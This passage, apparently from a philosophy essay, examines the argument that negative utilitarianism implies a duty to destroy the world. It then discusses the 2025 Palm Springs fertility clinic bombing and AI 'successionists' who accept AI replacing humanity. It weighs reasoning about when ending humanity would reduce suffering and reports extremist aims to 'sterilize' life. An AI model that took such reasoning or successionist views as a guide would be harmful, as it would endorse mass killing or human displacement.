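6. But using it would be wicked.
7. So the first premise is false.

Smart stipulates the second premise, and the third is hard to deny. Popper's word "avoidable" does not block the argument, because the weapon would make all later human suffering avoidable. The fourth step is less secure because it assumes that killing humans would not increase suffering among other animals, which defenders of the theory have challenged. Smart could avoid this objection by giving the ruler a weapon that kills every sentient creature.

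The sixth premise is the key moral claim, and Smart supports it mainly by appealing to what we would all think. He adds that an ordinary utilitarian could defend the judgement by pointing to the happiness in the lives destroyed, which a negative utilitarian cannot do. In a footnote, he wonders whether conscious experience is so remarkable that it would be wrong to deprive the unborn of it, but he admits that the metaphysics behind this feeling is odd.

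The problem also arises without a doomsday weapon. Smart points out that killing someone painlessly would spare them all future suffering. A negative utilitarian could object that the victim's family would grieve or lose its income, and that society would become chaotic without a rule against murder. Smart replies that the grief would be irrational if death had benefited the victim, and that a state could prevent chaos by licensing the killings. The killing would not even have to be painless, because most people's future toothaches and illnesses would usually cause more suffering than the brief pain of a stabbing.

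### Could a ban on tyranny stop the ruler?

Popper listed two other principles alongside the reduction of suffering, which Smart summarises as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". A ruler who kills everyone without asking them looks intolerant and tyrannical, so Smart concedes that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper. He gives two reasons why the principles would still not prevent the world's destruction.

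The first is that they are not basic principles. We should resist even a kindly tyrant because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but after the weapon goes off nobody is left to suffer that misery. If we oppose tyranny only because of the suffering it causes, this gives the ruler no reason not to use the weapon. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* notes that Popper described the fight against tyranny as an attempt to safeguard the other two principles, which lends this objection some support.

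Smart's second reason is that even if the principles stood on their own, they would conflict with the duty to minimise suffering, and anyone who took that duty seriously should let it override them. This reason is much weaker than the first, because someone can take suffering very seriously and still think a ruler has no right to kill people to prevent it. Smart's reply works only if the duty to minimise suffering always overrides other duties, which is close to assuming that it is the only basic duty.

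For the same reason, the argument does not refute Popper. In *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), J. J. C. Smart thought that charity forbids reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in the sense used by Smart's brother, R. N. Smart, because Popper had at least two other principles. Otherwise, he wrote, Popper would have been "a singularly muddle headed one". Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), reports that Popper later accepted that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the criterion of right action. According to Ord, Popper said he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering disputes this account because Popper also called the fight against suffering a duty and never limited it to governments. But both agree that Popper was not a negative utilitarian.

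### Two options, and then a paradise

A simple example shows how the theories differ. Suppose keeping the world would produce 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and ending it painlessly would produce neither. Traditional utilitarianism subtracts suffering from happiness, so keeping the world scores 100 − 30 = 70 and ending it scores 0. A traditional utilitarian would therefore keep it.

According to strict negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no alternative would lead to less total suffering. Suppose that keeping the world would lead to 100 units of happiness and 30 of suffering, and that ending it painlessly would lead to none of either. The theory then implies that one ought to end it. Raising the happiness to a million units would change nothing, because the theory counts only suffering. By this standard, even a painful method of ending the world would be better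 than keeping it if the method caused fewer than 30 units of suffering.

With 30 units of suffering, however, the negative utilitarian still has a defence. Those units might include torture, famine and the deaths of children, and it is not absurd to doubt whether other people's happiness makes up for them. This defence is unavailable in a harder case, which Knutsson credits to the philosopher David Pearce. The world has become a paradise, but if it continues there will be some suffering, which may be mild and brief. Suppose it contains 1,000 units of happiness and one of suffering. A strict negative utilitarian who could painlessly kill everyone in it would still have a duty to do so, because that would reduce the suffering from one unit to zero.

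Ord has a similar case in which nobody dies. A resident of a utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, but the pleasure of smelling the rose outweighs the pain. If the only way to prevent the prick were to reduce everyone to a life of potatoes and background music, a negative utilitarian would have to do it. This version shows that the paradise case seems wrong partly because the theory gives no weight to a loss that almost everyone would mind, and not only because the case involves killing.

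If the paradise contained no suffering, keeping it and painlessly ending it would be equally good on the strict theory. Killing everyone would then be permissible but not a duty, which is almost as troubling.

### Which versions imply the conclusion?

Ord distinguishes four versions of negative utilitarianism by how much weight they give happiness. The strict version, which he calls absolute, gives it none. The lexical version uses happiness only to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. It would therefore rule out destroying a paradise free of pain, but would require destroying it if anyone there suffered even a pinprick.

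The weak version gives weight to both happiness and suffering, but more to suffering. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, keeping the world in the first example scores 100 − 30*w*. The score is 40 when *w* is 2, so keeping the world is better, but −20 when *w* is 4, so a painless end would be better. The two options are equal when *w* is 3⅓. In the paradise, suffering would need to count more than 1,000 times as much as happiness for ending the world to be better. A weak negative utilitarian can therefore reject world destruction in both cases, but not in a world with enough suffering. The same is true of a traditional utilitarian, for whom *w* is 1.

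Ord objects that the weight may be meaningless, because there is no natural unit for measuring both happiness and suffering. The objection also applies to the numbers in the example, which illustrate how the theories work, but nobody can measure real happiness and suffering this way.

Lexical threshold views fall between the lexical and weak versions. On these views, happiness can outweigh a pinprick, but no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some threshold. Pearce, whom Ord takes to hold such a view, denies that any amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Hedenius's theory also appears to be a lexical threshold view.

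In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) formulates the threshold view in terms of whole lives. On this view, some level of lifetime suffering is so terrible that adding even one life at that level makes a population worse, however many good lives are added with it. In symbols, X ≻ X + Y + [T], where X is any population, Y is any population of good lives, T is the level of the tortured life, and ≻ means "is better than".

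Mogensen derives this from two claims that many people would accept. The first is that some number of tortured lives, *m*, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives would outweigh the good ones, however many there are. The first claim implies that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than *k* of them, *m* tortured lives would be no worse than *m* × *k* slightly bad lives, which contradicts the first claim. One tortured life is therefore worse than enough slightly bad lives to outweigh all the good ones, so no number of good lives can make up for it.

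The derivation assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "better than" is transitive, and that people whose lives stay the same do not affect the ranking. Mogensen does not claim that we should accept the result. Ord thinks a threshold view has a strange consequence. If we reduce agony to a pinprick in barely noticeable steps, at some point one pain must be infinitely worse than another almost like it, unless there is an equally strange jump in how numbers of pinpricks or amounts of happiness count.

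A threshold view seems to favour extinction, because somebody in the future will almost certainly live a life below the threshold. Mogensen gives two reasons why it need not. The first is that the threshold could be so low that we cannot be confident anyone will ever fall below it. But people have already suffered so extremely that a threshold that low would probably exclude the horrors that make the view attractive. The second reason is better. The view only ranks outcomes, so a person could accept the ranking and still believe that killing is forbidden or that humanity is worth conserving for other reasons. The formula is also about adding lives, so taken alone it supports ending births more directly than killing people already alive.

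Preference-based versions count frustrated wishes instead of painful experiences. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, so killing everyone would frustrate billions of strong wishes even if nobody felt anything. The philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist doubt that this is enough to rule out destroying the world. They point out that a wish may need a living person to have it, in which case the dead have no frustrated wishes. Even if the wishes of the dead count, the people who would otherwise live in future might have many more frustrated wishes. These versions therefore still imply a duty to destroy the world if its future would be long and disappointing enough, but they give a stronger reason than experience-based versions to spare a paradise in which almost everyone gets what they want.

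| Theory | 100 happiness, 30 suffering | Paradise with one mild pain |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional utilitarianism | Keep | Keep |
| Strict negative | End | End |
| Lexical | End | End |
| Lexical threshold | End only if some of the suffering passes the threshold | Keep |
| Weak | End only if suffering counts over 3⅓ times as much | End only if it counts over 1,000 times as much |
| Preference-based | Depends on how many wishes the future would frustrate | Keep, if the wishes of the dead count |

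All these verdicts depend on the assumption that consequences alone determine what is right. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that philosophers have often combined a special concern for suffering with other values that would prohibit destroying the world. Someone who does this is not a utilitarian, but may still give suffering as much priority as Popper did.

### An objection and never a programme

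Smart described the ruler's duty in order to reject it. His argument is a reductio, which assumes a theory, derives something unacceptable from it and concludes that the theory is false. When he calls the world-exploder "the saviour of mankind", he is mocking the theory. He grants that the theory has some advantages as a political principle, because people agree more readily about evils than about goods. A reader who wanted to use his paper as a plan of action would have to accept the first five steps and then deny that killing everyone is wicked.

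Later philosophers have used the argument in the same way. Knutsson lists J. J. C. Smart, Ord and Torbjörn Tännsjö, all critics of negative utilitarianism, among those who have endorsed it. Arrhenius and Bykvist endorsed it too, although they describe themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family". Their position is consistent because they can reject the strict version of the theory and still give suffering extra weight.

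The strict theory has few academic defenders. Ord writes that no mainstream philosopher he knows of has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering answers with a list that Knutsson compiled, but many of its entries are qualified. J. W. N. Watkins, for example, called himself only "sort of" a negative utilitarian, and Hedenius held a similar view rather than the same one. Ord is wrong about the wider family of views but closer to the truth about the version that Smart attacked. Knutsson complains that talk of violence in this debate has portrayed the negative utilitarian as "a dangerous fanatic". That portrayal comes from a thought experiment, not from anything these philosophers did or proposed.

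Tabatabaei (2026), in *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World*, also draws a practical warning from the argument, that people who set out to reduce suffering can slide towards eliminating those who suffer. The examples include parents who kill their children to protect them and the mass suicides at Jonestown and Heaven's Gate. These cases show that people sometimes kill themselves or others to escape suffering, but they are poor evidence that negative utilitarianism leads anyone to do so, because Tabatabaei does not show that the people involved held the theory. Most of them also wanted to escape lives or a world they saw as unbearable, whereas Smart's ruler would have to kill happy people too.

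## How do negative utilitarians answer, and do other theories do better?

Negative utilitarians have two main answers to the world destruction argument. The first is that rival theories would also make it right to kill everyone in some circumstances. The second is that destroying the world would not reduce suffering in practice. The first answer largely succeeds, but it shows only that negative utilitarianism is no worse on this point than closely related theories. The second is fairly strong today, but it depends on facts that could change.

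### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Philosophers who use the world destruction argument often favour a related theory, usually traditional utilitarianism. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) describes three cases in which traditional utilitarianism would also make it right to kill everyone.

In the simplest case, the future would contain more suffering than happiness if sentient life continued. Ending sentient life painlessly would raise the future total of happiness minus suffering from below zero to zero, so traditional utilitarianism implies that someone who could do this should. J. J. C. Smart thought that only a pessimist like the philosopher Schopenhauer, who believed that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy, would reach this conclusion. Knutsson disagrees because the total for the whole future could be negative even if most people alive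 today are happy.

The other two cases involve replacement. In "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines or brains in vats, who would have slightly more well-being in total. In "Suboptimal Paradise", the victims' world has no suffering, but their replacements would be slightly better off still. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases.

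The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a similar "Replacement Argument" in 1984, in which the new people are exactly as happy as the old ones. Jamieson wrote that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because it seemed vulnerable to this argument and one other. Knutsson finds that academics have barely mentioned the Replacement Argument since, although they still cite R. N. Smart's argument against negative utilitarianism.

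To see how much replacement matters, suppose the ruler in the earlier example had a third option, which is to kill everyone painlessly and replace them with beings who would have 300 units of happiness and 60 of suffering.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the world | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| End it painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 300 | 60 | 240 |

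A traditional utilitarian would keep the world if the only alternative were ending it, but now that replacement is possible, has a duty to kill everyone and replace them. A strict negative utilitarian would still end the world, but would rank replacement last because it doubles the suffering. If the ruler could only keep the world or replace everyone, the strict negative utilitarian would spare the people now alive and the traditional utilitarian would kill them.

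Giving suffering extra weight does not help them either. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, keeping the world scores 100 − 30*w* and replacing everyone scores 300 − 60*w*. Replacement is best when *w* is below 5 and ending the world is best when *w* is above 5, so keeping everyone alive is never the best option. Different numbers could change this, but the example shows that a more moderate theory is not always safer.

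A traditional utilitarian might reply that their theory at least calls for killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson answers that this means little unless someone can explain how to count possible situations. The example also shows that each theory sometimes calls for killing people when the other does not.

### Is one kind of killing worse?

Knutsson thinks killing people to create happier ones is harder to defend than killing to prevent suffering. Most people accept some killing that prevents harm, such as putting down an injured animal, shooting someone about to commit murder, or fighting a war to stop further violence. Creating happy beings does not seem enough to justify killing anyone.

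This is a real difference, but the examples make negative utilitarianism look better than it should. The injured animal benefits from its own death, and the would-be murderer is the source of the danger, but most of the world-exploder's victims would be neither in agony nor threatening anyone. A closer comparison would be killing a contented bystander to save a stranger from torture, which is much harder to accept. In the paradise with one mild pain, the strict theory would require billions of deaths to prevent something like a pinprick, which is not obviously better than requiring them for a slight gain in happiness.

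Some traditional utilitarians might welcome replacement. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has endorsed the world destruction argument, wrote in 2016 that humans should step down if wiser and happier beings could take their place. In a passage that Knutsson translates, Tännsjö imagines a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Tännsjö may have had a gradual, peaceful change in mind, and Knutsson knows of no place where Tännsjö defends killing people to bring it about. But traditional utilitarianism gives no reason to prefer the peaceful route if killing everyone would produce slightly more well-being.

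Knutsson also replies, more radically, that positive well-being does not exist. He reports that even at the high points of his life he has mainly felt relief, and that he has never noticed an experience he would call better than neutral. If this were true of everyone, the 100 units of happiness in the example would be zero, and a traditional utilitarian would have to end the world too. Knutsson accepts that the disagreement may rest on basic judgements about how to describe experience. His own experience is unlikely to persuade people who think they have felt joy.

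### Would destroying the world reduce suffering?

A negative utilitarian can accept everything the theory implies about imaginary weapons and still deny that anyone should try to destroy the real world. Knutsson collects several reasons for denying this, some much stronger than others.

One answer is that if only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, with more room to multiply and nobody to help them. Many species have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young. But human extinction would also end animal farming. Knutsson cites the economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields, who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but Norwood gave chickens raised for meat 3, while Shields gave them −8. If experts disagree this much about farmed chickens, nobody can be confident about whether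 animals as a whole would suffer more without us.

Another reply is that sentient life could evolve again, so destroying the world might not end suffering for good. But the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, so a long period without sentient life would still lower the total. The reply works only if the new creatures would suffer much more than the old ones would have, perhaps because they developed a civilisation that spread suffering through space. Knutsson calls it an open question whether such a civilisation would cause more suffering than ours, and notes that it might not have time to evolve.

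Surviving humans might also reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, as David Pearce has suggested, or settle regions of space that crueller aliens would otherwise take. But they might instead spread suffering to other planets, so someone who expected the worst of humanity could turn this reply into an argument for extinction. An undecided person would have a reason to wait, because extinction, unlike a decision to survive, is irreversible. A negative utilitarian would still count the suffering that happened in the meantime against waiting.

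A stronger reply is that an attempt would probably fail. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) points out that a failed attempt would increase suffering overall, so a utilitarian who knew the odds would not try. Knutsson reviews the usual doomsday scenarios and finds that most would be extremely difficult to carry out or would leave survivors. He thinks AI is one of the more likely causes of extinction, but a poor choice for someone trying to minimise suffering, because it might create vast numbers of new sentient beings.

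This reply depends on how bad failure would be as well as how likely it is, so low odds of success do not settle the matter. Suppose success would prevent *S* units of future suffering and failure would add *F*. An attempt would reduce expected suffering only if its chance of success were greater than *F* ÷ (*S* + *F*). If failure would add as much suffering as success would prevent, that chance would have to be more than 50%. Failure might leave millions of people injured, bereaved and hungry, and make surviving societies more brutal. But someone who thought the future held an enormous amount of suffering might consider even that small by comparison.

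Cooperation is probably the best practical reason for negative utilitarians to oppose violence. Almost everyone wants less suffering, so people who care about it most can achieve a great deal by working with others on shared aims. They would lose that help if they tried to kill their partners. This is a good reason as long as they still need other people, but it is weaker for someone who already has a working doomsday button, because they would need nobody after pressing it.

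Knutsson adds an unusual argument that would still apply to that person. The universe may be so large that it contains many agents who reason similarly and face similar choices. If one agent imposes its values on everyone around it, that is evidence that others will do the same with values the first agent would hate. The choice would not cause the others to act, so the argument requires a decision theory in which an agent considers what its choice is evidence of as well as what it causes. Many people reject such theories, and few would rely on one for a decision this important.

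Nearly all of these considerations also matter to a traditional utilitarian, although sometimes in different ways. Knutsson compares the possibility that killing everyone will one day be the best way to minimise suffering with the possibility that killing and replacing everyone will one day be the best way to maximise well-being. His rough judgement is that the two are about equally likely, and he argues that anyone who thinks negative utilitarianism is more dangerous in practice needs to explain why.

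### Why good habits do not solve the problem

Utilitarians often reply to disturbing examples by saying that people should not calculate consequences before every decision. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that people usually do more good by developing good habits and following simple moral rules. A person with a firm habit of not killing would not murder a patient to save five others, even if the murder would be for the best.

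This advice leaves the theory's standard of right action unchanged. If killing everyone would lead to the least suffering, it would still be the right act, and a person whose good habits kept them from doing it would have acted wrongly. Knutsson adds that the best habits may differ from person to person, so if killing everyone would be right, it would probably be best for at least one president, dictator or business leader to be ready to do it. Some versions of the view also tell people to set their habits aside and calculate when the stakes are high enough, and the stakes are highest when deciding whether to kill everyone.

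The appeal to habits fails as a defence of the theory, but the habits could still save lives. Someone with a lifelong horror of killing might be unable to destroy the world even after concluding that it would be right. People can also often sense when someone's character is frightening, so a utilitarian who wants their help has a practical reason to become someone who would never consider destroying the world. Traditional utilitarians can make the same points.

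### Ord's objections and the replies to them

Ord has objections to negative utilitarianism that do not depend on killing. His main one starts with the trade-offs people make every day, such as working hard to afford better food or sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, where the units measure how much each affects a person's well-being. If suffering counts more than twice as much as happiness, the exchange is wrong even though it benefits everybody. Ord concludes that the theory systematically harms people.

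He also extends R. N. Smart's point about painless killing to ordinary deaths and health care. Under negative utilitarianism, other things being equal, the death of one's mother would be about as good as preventing all suffering in the rest of her life, and the best health service would usually be the one that saved the fewest lives.

In a detailed reply, the Center for Reducing Suffering argues that most everyday trade-offs exchange one kind of suffering for another, since exercise prevents illness, for example, and reaching the theatre on time prevents embarrassment and regret. Knutsson (2016), in an earlier response to Ord, argues that a healthy person who works out may not be suffering at all. These points answer Ord's everyday examples well, but not the 5-for-10 exchange, in which he stipulates that everyone benefits.

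The Center replies that suffering of a given intensity may harm a person more than equally intense happiness benefits them, so the exchange might not be good for anyone. This is plausible, but it brings the weak version of the theory very close to traditional utilitarianism with a different measure of well-being.

On death and health care, the Center replies that a person can prevent far more suffering in others than they experience themselves, and that on preference-based versions of the theory, a thwarted wish to live is bad in itself. It suggests that a negative utilitarian would copy Belgium or the Netherlands, which offer pain relief and voluntary euthanasia, rather than a country where patients die for lack of treatment. This is a sensible account of what such a person should do in practice, but it does not answer Ord's complaint about the purely experience-based theory, on which an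 unnoticed, painless death would still be a benefit if it had no effect on anyone else.

The Center also suspects that Ord's examples rely on a bias towards whatever already exists, because he starts with a joyful world and asks whether we should spoil it. If we had to create a world from nothing, it would be less clear that we should choose one with intense joy and a little pain over one in which everyone is perfectly content. Starting from nothing helps test whether happiness can outweigh pain, but it cannot show that killing is acceptable, because nobody exists to be killed. To a utilitarian, ending a world and declining to create it are equivalent if they have the same results. Anyone who sees a great moral difference between them has a reason to reject both kinds of utilitarianism.

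### Does it help that the rival is just as bad?

Some critics of negative utilitarianism accept Knutsson's comparison. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson wrote in a 2022 draft that many common objections to the theory have counterparts for classical utilitarianism. He concluded that these objections are of little use in choosing between the two theories, and looked for new ones that apply only to negative utilitarianism. The Center replies that classical utilitarianism faces worse versions of the new objections too.

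But if two theories both permit killing everyone, a reader can reject both. Knutsson's argument allows for this, because he claims only that the world destruction argument is no reason to *prefer* traditional utilitarianism. He extends the point to prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and to theories that combine utilitarian aims with virtue. For example, a theory that valued beauty and courage as well as happiness might allow a courageous person to replace the world with a more beautiful one.

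Each of these theories implies that a good enough result can justify killing innocent people who want to live. A theory that gives people a right not to be killed for the benefit of others rules out both world destruction and replacement, however much weight it gives to suffering. R. N. Smart's argument is therefore still a good objection to strict negative utilitarianism, but it isn't a good reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism.

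### Häyry's revision

Matti Häyry, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, tried in 2023 to build a form of negative utilitarianism that would not require anyone to destroy the world. His theory still gives no weight to happiness, but it aims to reduce the frustration of two fundamental needs, the need to avoid suffering and the need to live by one's own will, which he calls autonomy. Häyry holds that frustrating a person's autonomy is as bad as making them suffer, and bad even if it causes no suffering.

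Häyry uses a series of questions to decide when somebody has a duty:

1. Does a choice or situation frustrate someone's fundamental needs?
2. Do they freely accept it? If so, nobody has a duty to act.
3. If they do not accept it, can they deal with it themselves? If so, doing so would be sensible, but nobody else has a duty to do it for them.
4. If they need help, would helping them frustrate the fundamental needs of others? If not, someone has a duty to help. If it would, a wider ethical inquiry has to settle the matter.

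Häyry concludes that humanity would be wise to choose extinction if everyone agreed, but would have no duty to do so. Nobody could press what he calls the "Big Red Button" on behalf of people who wanted to live. "As long as there are those who object, nothing will be done," he writes. He would not kill other animals to end their suffering either, since they also try to stay alive.

In *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, the independent philosopher Karim Akerma doubts that adding autonomy changes the result. He argues that ignoring a person's wishes matters only if it leaves some conscious being worse off. If a scientist destroyed the Earth in a thousandth of a second, nobody would notice and nobody would be left with a frustrated wish. Akerma accepts the "grotesquely counterintuitive" implication that killing one person in a robbery is worse than instantly ending humanity, because the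 robbery leaves a frightened society behind.

This objection assumes that a violation of autonomy is bad only if somebody experiences its effects, which Häyry denies. Most people would side with Häyry, since they think a murderer wrongs a sleeping victim who never wakes up. If anything, Akerma's robbery example makes Häyry's position look better.

Häyry's own procedure has a more serious problem. He rules out pressing the button because humanity as a whole can accept its continued existence. But some people suffer terribly and have not accepted it, and future people cannot accept it in advance. When he discusses parenthood, he argues that having children imposes frustration on people who never agreed to it, and he sends the question to a wider inquiry. By the same reasoning, he ought to send the question of the button there too, because pressing it would spare some people's needs by violating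 those of others.

The wider inquiry would surely forbid pressing the button, but for reasons outside negative utilitarianism. Autonomy alone cannot supply the prohibition. If the aim were only to minimise violations of autonomy, killing everyone once might prevent far more violations in later centuries. Häyry protects people by refusing to add up needs and trade one person's against another's, which he describes as a limit on utilitarianism taken from rule-based ethics. His revision avoids endorsing world destruction because it is no longer the kind of theory that R. N. Smart attacked. A traditional utilitarian could avoid endorsing replacement by adding a similar limit.

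### What would restrain someone who had the means?

Akerma says he would not press the button himself, because he would be afraid that it might not work and because he could not overcome his instinct for self-preservation. Neither reason concerns the morality of the act, and people do not always do what their theories imply. That leaves the question of which arguments would restrain an imaginary believer who acted strictly on the duty to minimise suffering.

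| Reason not to act | If the weapon might fail | If it would certainly and painlessly kill all sentient life |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals would go on suffering | Some force | None |
| Sentient life could evolve again | Little | Little |
| Humans could reduce suffering elsewhere | Depends on one's hopes for humanity | The same |
| Failure would make things worse | Strong | None |
| Cooperation achieves more | Strong | Weak |
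| Ingrained habits | Depends on the person | Depends on the person |
| Killing innocent people is forbidden | Strong | Strong |

The second column describes the real world, where nobody has a weapon that is certain to work. There, a careful negative utilitarian has good reasons not to try to end humanity. But these practical reasons work only if the person judges the facts correctly. Someone who believed the same theory but overestimated the chance of success, or had given up on cooperation, could feel much less restraint. Better technology would also weaken the argument from failure, which is currently one of the strongest.

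A firm rule against killing innocent people does not require any such estimate. It would stop a believer who was badly mistaken about the odds as well as one whose weapon was certain to work.

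## Has anyone acted on the belief that humanity should end?

In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group or individual that had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism as its platform. That still seems to be literally true, but in May 2025 a Californian, Guy Edward Bartkus, acted on a closely related belief when he bombed a fertility clinic. He objected to life itself, and his writings expressed a wish to rid the planet of it.

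Successionists accept human extinction for a more hopeful reason. They believe that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be acceptable if it did, usually because they think AI would be a better successor. No successionist is known to have attacked anyone over this belief, but some work at the companies building advanced AI.

### The Palm Springs bombing

The bomb went off outside American Reproductive Centers in Palm Springs, California, late on the morning of 17 May 2025. Michigan Public's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* (2025) reports that the blast killed one person, injured four and threw debris for blocks. The person killed was Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, about an hour's drive away. The explosion gutted the clinic, according to NewsNation's *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic bombing left behind ‘anti-pro-life’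 writings*, but the embryos stored there survived. The clinic had no patients that day, though it is unclear whether Bartkus knew this.

Akil Davis, the head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, quickly called the bombing "an intentional act of terrorism", according to Fortune, which also reports that Bartkus had tried to record or stream the attack. Officials said that he had "nihilistic ideations" and had chosen the clinic deliberately, according to *Suspect in Palm Springs Bombing Died in Blast, Officials Say* (2025). The same article describes a recording, posted on a website that promotes ending life, in which a man says he is going to bomb an IVF clinic.

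The man in the recording was angry that he had been brought into existence without his consent. Lawfare likewise describes the bombing as a protest against his own existence and quotes his aim of "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life". It also reports that the manifesto attributed to him identified him as a promortalist, someone who thinks death is better than continued life.

The authorities described Bartkus's writings as "anti-pro-life". By "pro-lifers" he meant people who think life is good and worth creating, and he was not taking a side on abortion. ASIS International reports that a website apparently connected to the bombing argued for a war against such people.

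In June 2025, federal prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park of Washington state, with providing material support to terrorists. In their criminal complaint, they alleged that Park shared Bartkus's beliefs, sent him chemicals for making explosives, and stayed at Bartkus's home for about two weeks early that year. Park flew to Europe a few days after the bombing. Poland sent him back to the United States, where the FBI arrested him. He died in a federal jail in Los Angeles later in June, before his case went to trial.

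The allegation matters because Kallenborn and Ackerman think a group would need a shared ideology. Two men are not an organisation, but if the prosecutors were right, a man who wanted life to end found someone who agreed with him and was willing to help.

### Antinatalism, promortalism and efilism

The FBI said Bartkus seemed to hold antinatalist views. Antinatalists believe it is wrong to have children, a much milder position than the one in his manifesto.

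The best-known defence of antinatalism is *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), by the South African philosopher David Benatar. Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Someone who never exists therefore avoids all the pain of a life and misses nothing. This is an argument against starting lives, but people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live, and Benatar thinks death usually harms them. He would prefer humanity to die out by having no more children, and he objects to extinction by killing because it would cut lives short.

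Promortalism goes further and holds that people who already exist would be better off dead. Some of Benatar's critics argue that his reasoning leads there, because the dead, like people who never exist, do not miss pleasures. Benatar can answer that death defeats a living person's interests, whereas someone who never exists has none. But promortalism doesn't by itself imply that anyone may kill another person, because even certainty that a change would make someone better off doesn't give one the right to impose it.

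Efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, holds that all sentient life should end, including wild animals. The American video blogger Gary Mosher, who coined the word, sees life as a process that produces suffering for no good purpose. Efilism comes closest of the three to the conclusion that R. N. Smart drew from negative utilitarianism. Its followers often discuss an imaginary button that would end all life.

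Efilism also cannot rely on consent as easily as antinatalism can. Every human could in principle decide to stop having children, but other animals cannot agree to anything. Efilists who want animal life to end must therefore accept that somebody would have to impose this on the animals, if only by preventing them from breeding. That does not commit efilists to killing people or bombing a clinic. Many only argue for their view, and some think that violence would only add to the suffering they want to end.

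Antinatalists had good reason to reject the bombing on their own principles, because it injured people who had not consented to the risk. Moderators of antinatalist forums condemned the attack, and Reddit closed its main forum for efilism.

### Was Bartkus omnicidal?

Judged only by his writings, Bartkus comes closer to passing the three-part test than anyone else who has used violence. He wanted a planet without life, which would include the end of humanity. Unlike Eric Harris, he made no exception for friends or a chosen few, and unlike the founders of RISE, he did not hope to repopulate the Earth. He apparently expected to die himself. Sterilising the whole planet would also make the extinction permanent.

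The evidence that he wanted everyone killed is still thin. His "sterilizing" remark is a single phrase that could mean ending reproduction rather than killing everyone alive. James Lee's demands were ambiguous in the same way. His own promortalism makes the violent reading more likely but does not prove it. His target fits either reading, because a fertility clinic creates new lives. He is not known to have tried to kill enough people to threaten a town, let alone the species.

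Bartkus also tried to film the attack, and the website called for war. This suggests that he saw the bombing partly as propaganda and left it to others to carry on.

Bartkus is also a poor match for Smart's benevolent world-exploder, who acts out of compassion. Strict negative utilitarianism gives no weight to being born without consent unless it leads to suffering. A negative utilitarian who thought carefully about the consequences would have rejected the plan, because it was certain to frighten and injure people and could prevent few births at most. Lawfare describes the ideology behind the attack as despairing and misanthropic, and despair and misanthropy may have moved Bartkus as much as any argument did. One case is not enough to separate the effect of his belief from that of his state of mind.

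### A better successor

Successionists want intelligence or happiness to spread through the universe and do not think life is a disease, but they doubt that humans are the right creatures to spread them.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), when Sutton was asked about AI causing human extinction, he answered that if humans really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". He has also said that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it rather than fear or resist it.

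The remark about holding the universe back is a conditional moral judgement, which a person could accept while doubting that the condition is true. The remark about inevitability is a forecast and gives no reason to welcome the outcome, since most people resist death even though it is inevitable. Neither remark is a call to kill anyone.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced technology as fast as possible. He argues that someone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay attached to the human form. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes him as saying that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly called digital life the natural and desirable next step and accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for disagreeing.

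Musk's own position is now less clear. In October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took this to mean that AI should replace humanity. That is a natural reading, but a bootloader does not have to be destroyed once the computer is running, and one short post is not enough to show what Musk wants.

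The Vox article describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He asked why people should stand in AI's way if it could carry the flame further and have experiences and moral values beyond anything humans can imagine. The audience included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. One researcher at a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because the human spirit would live on in machines trained on human writing.

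Others at the symposium wanted humans to change rather than disappear. A biologist hoped that people would merge with AI and let it direct their evolution, though he thought only a select group would make the transition. Aum Shinrikyo and RISE also divided humanity into a chosen few and the rest, but RISE planned to kill the rest, whereas the biologist described a technological change that many people would miss out on.

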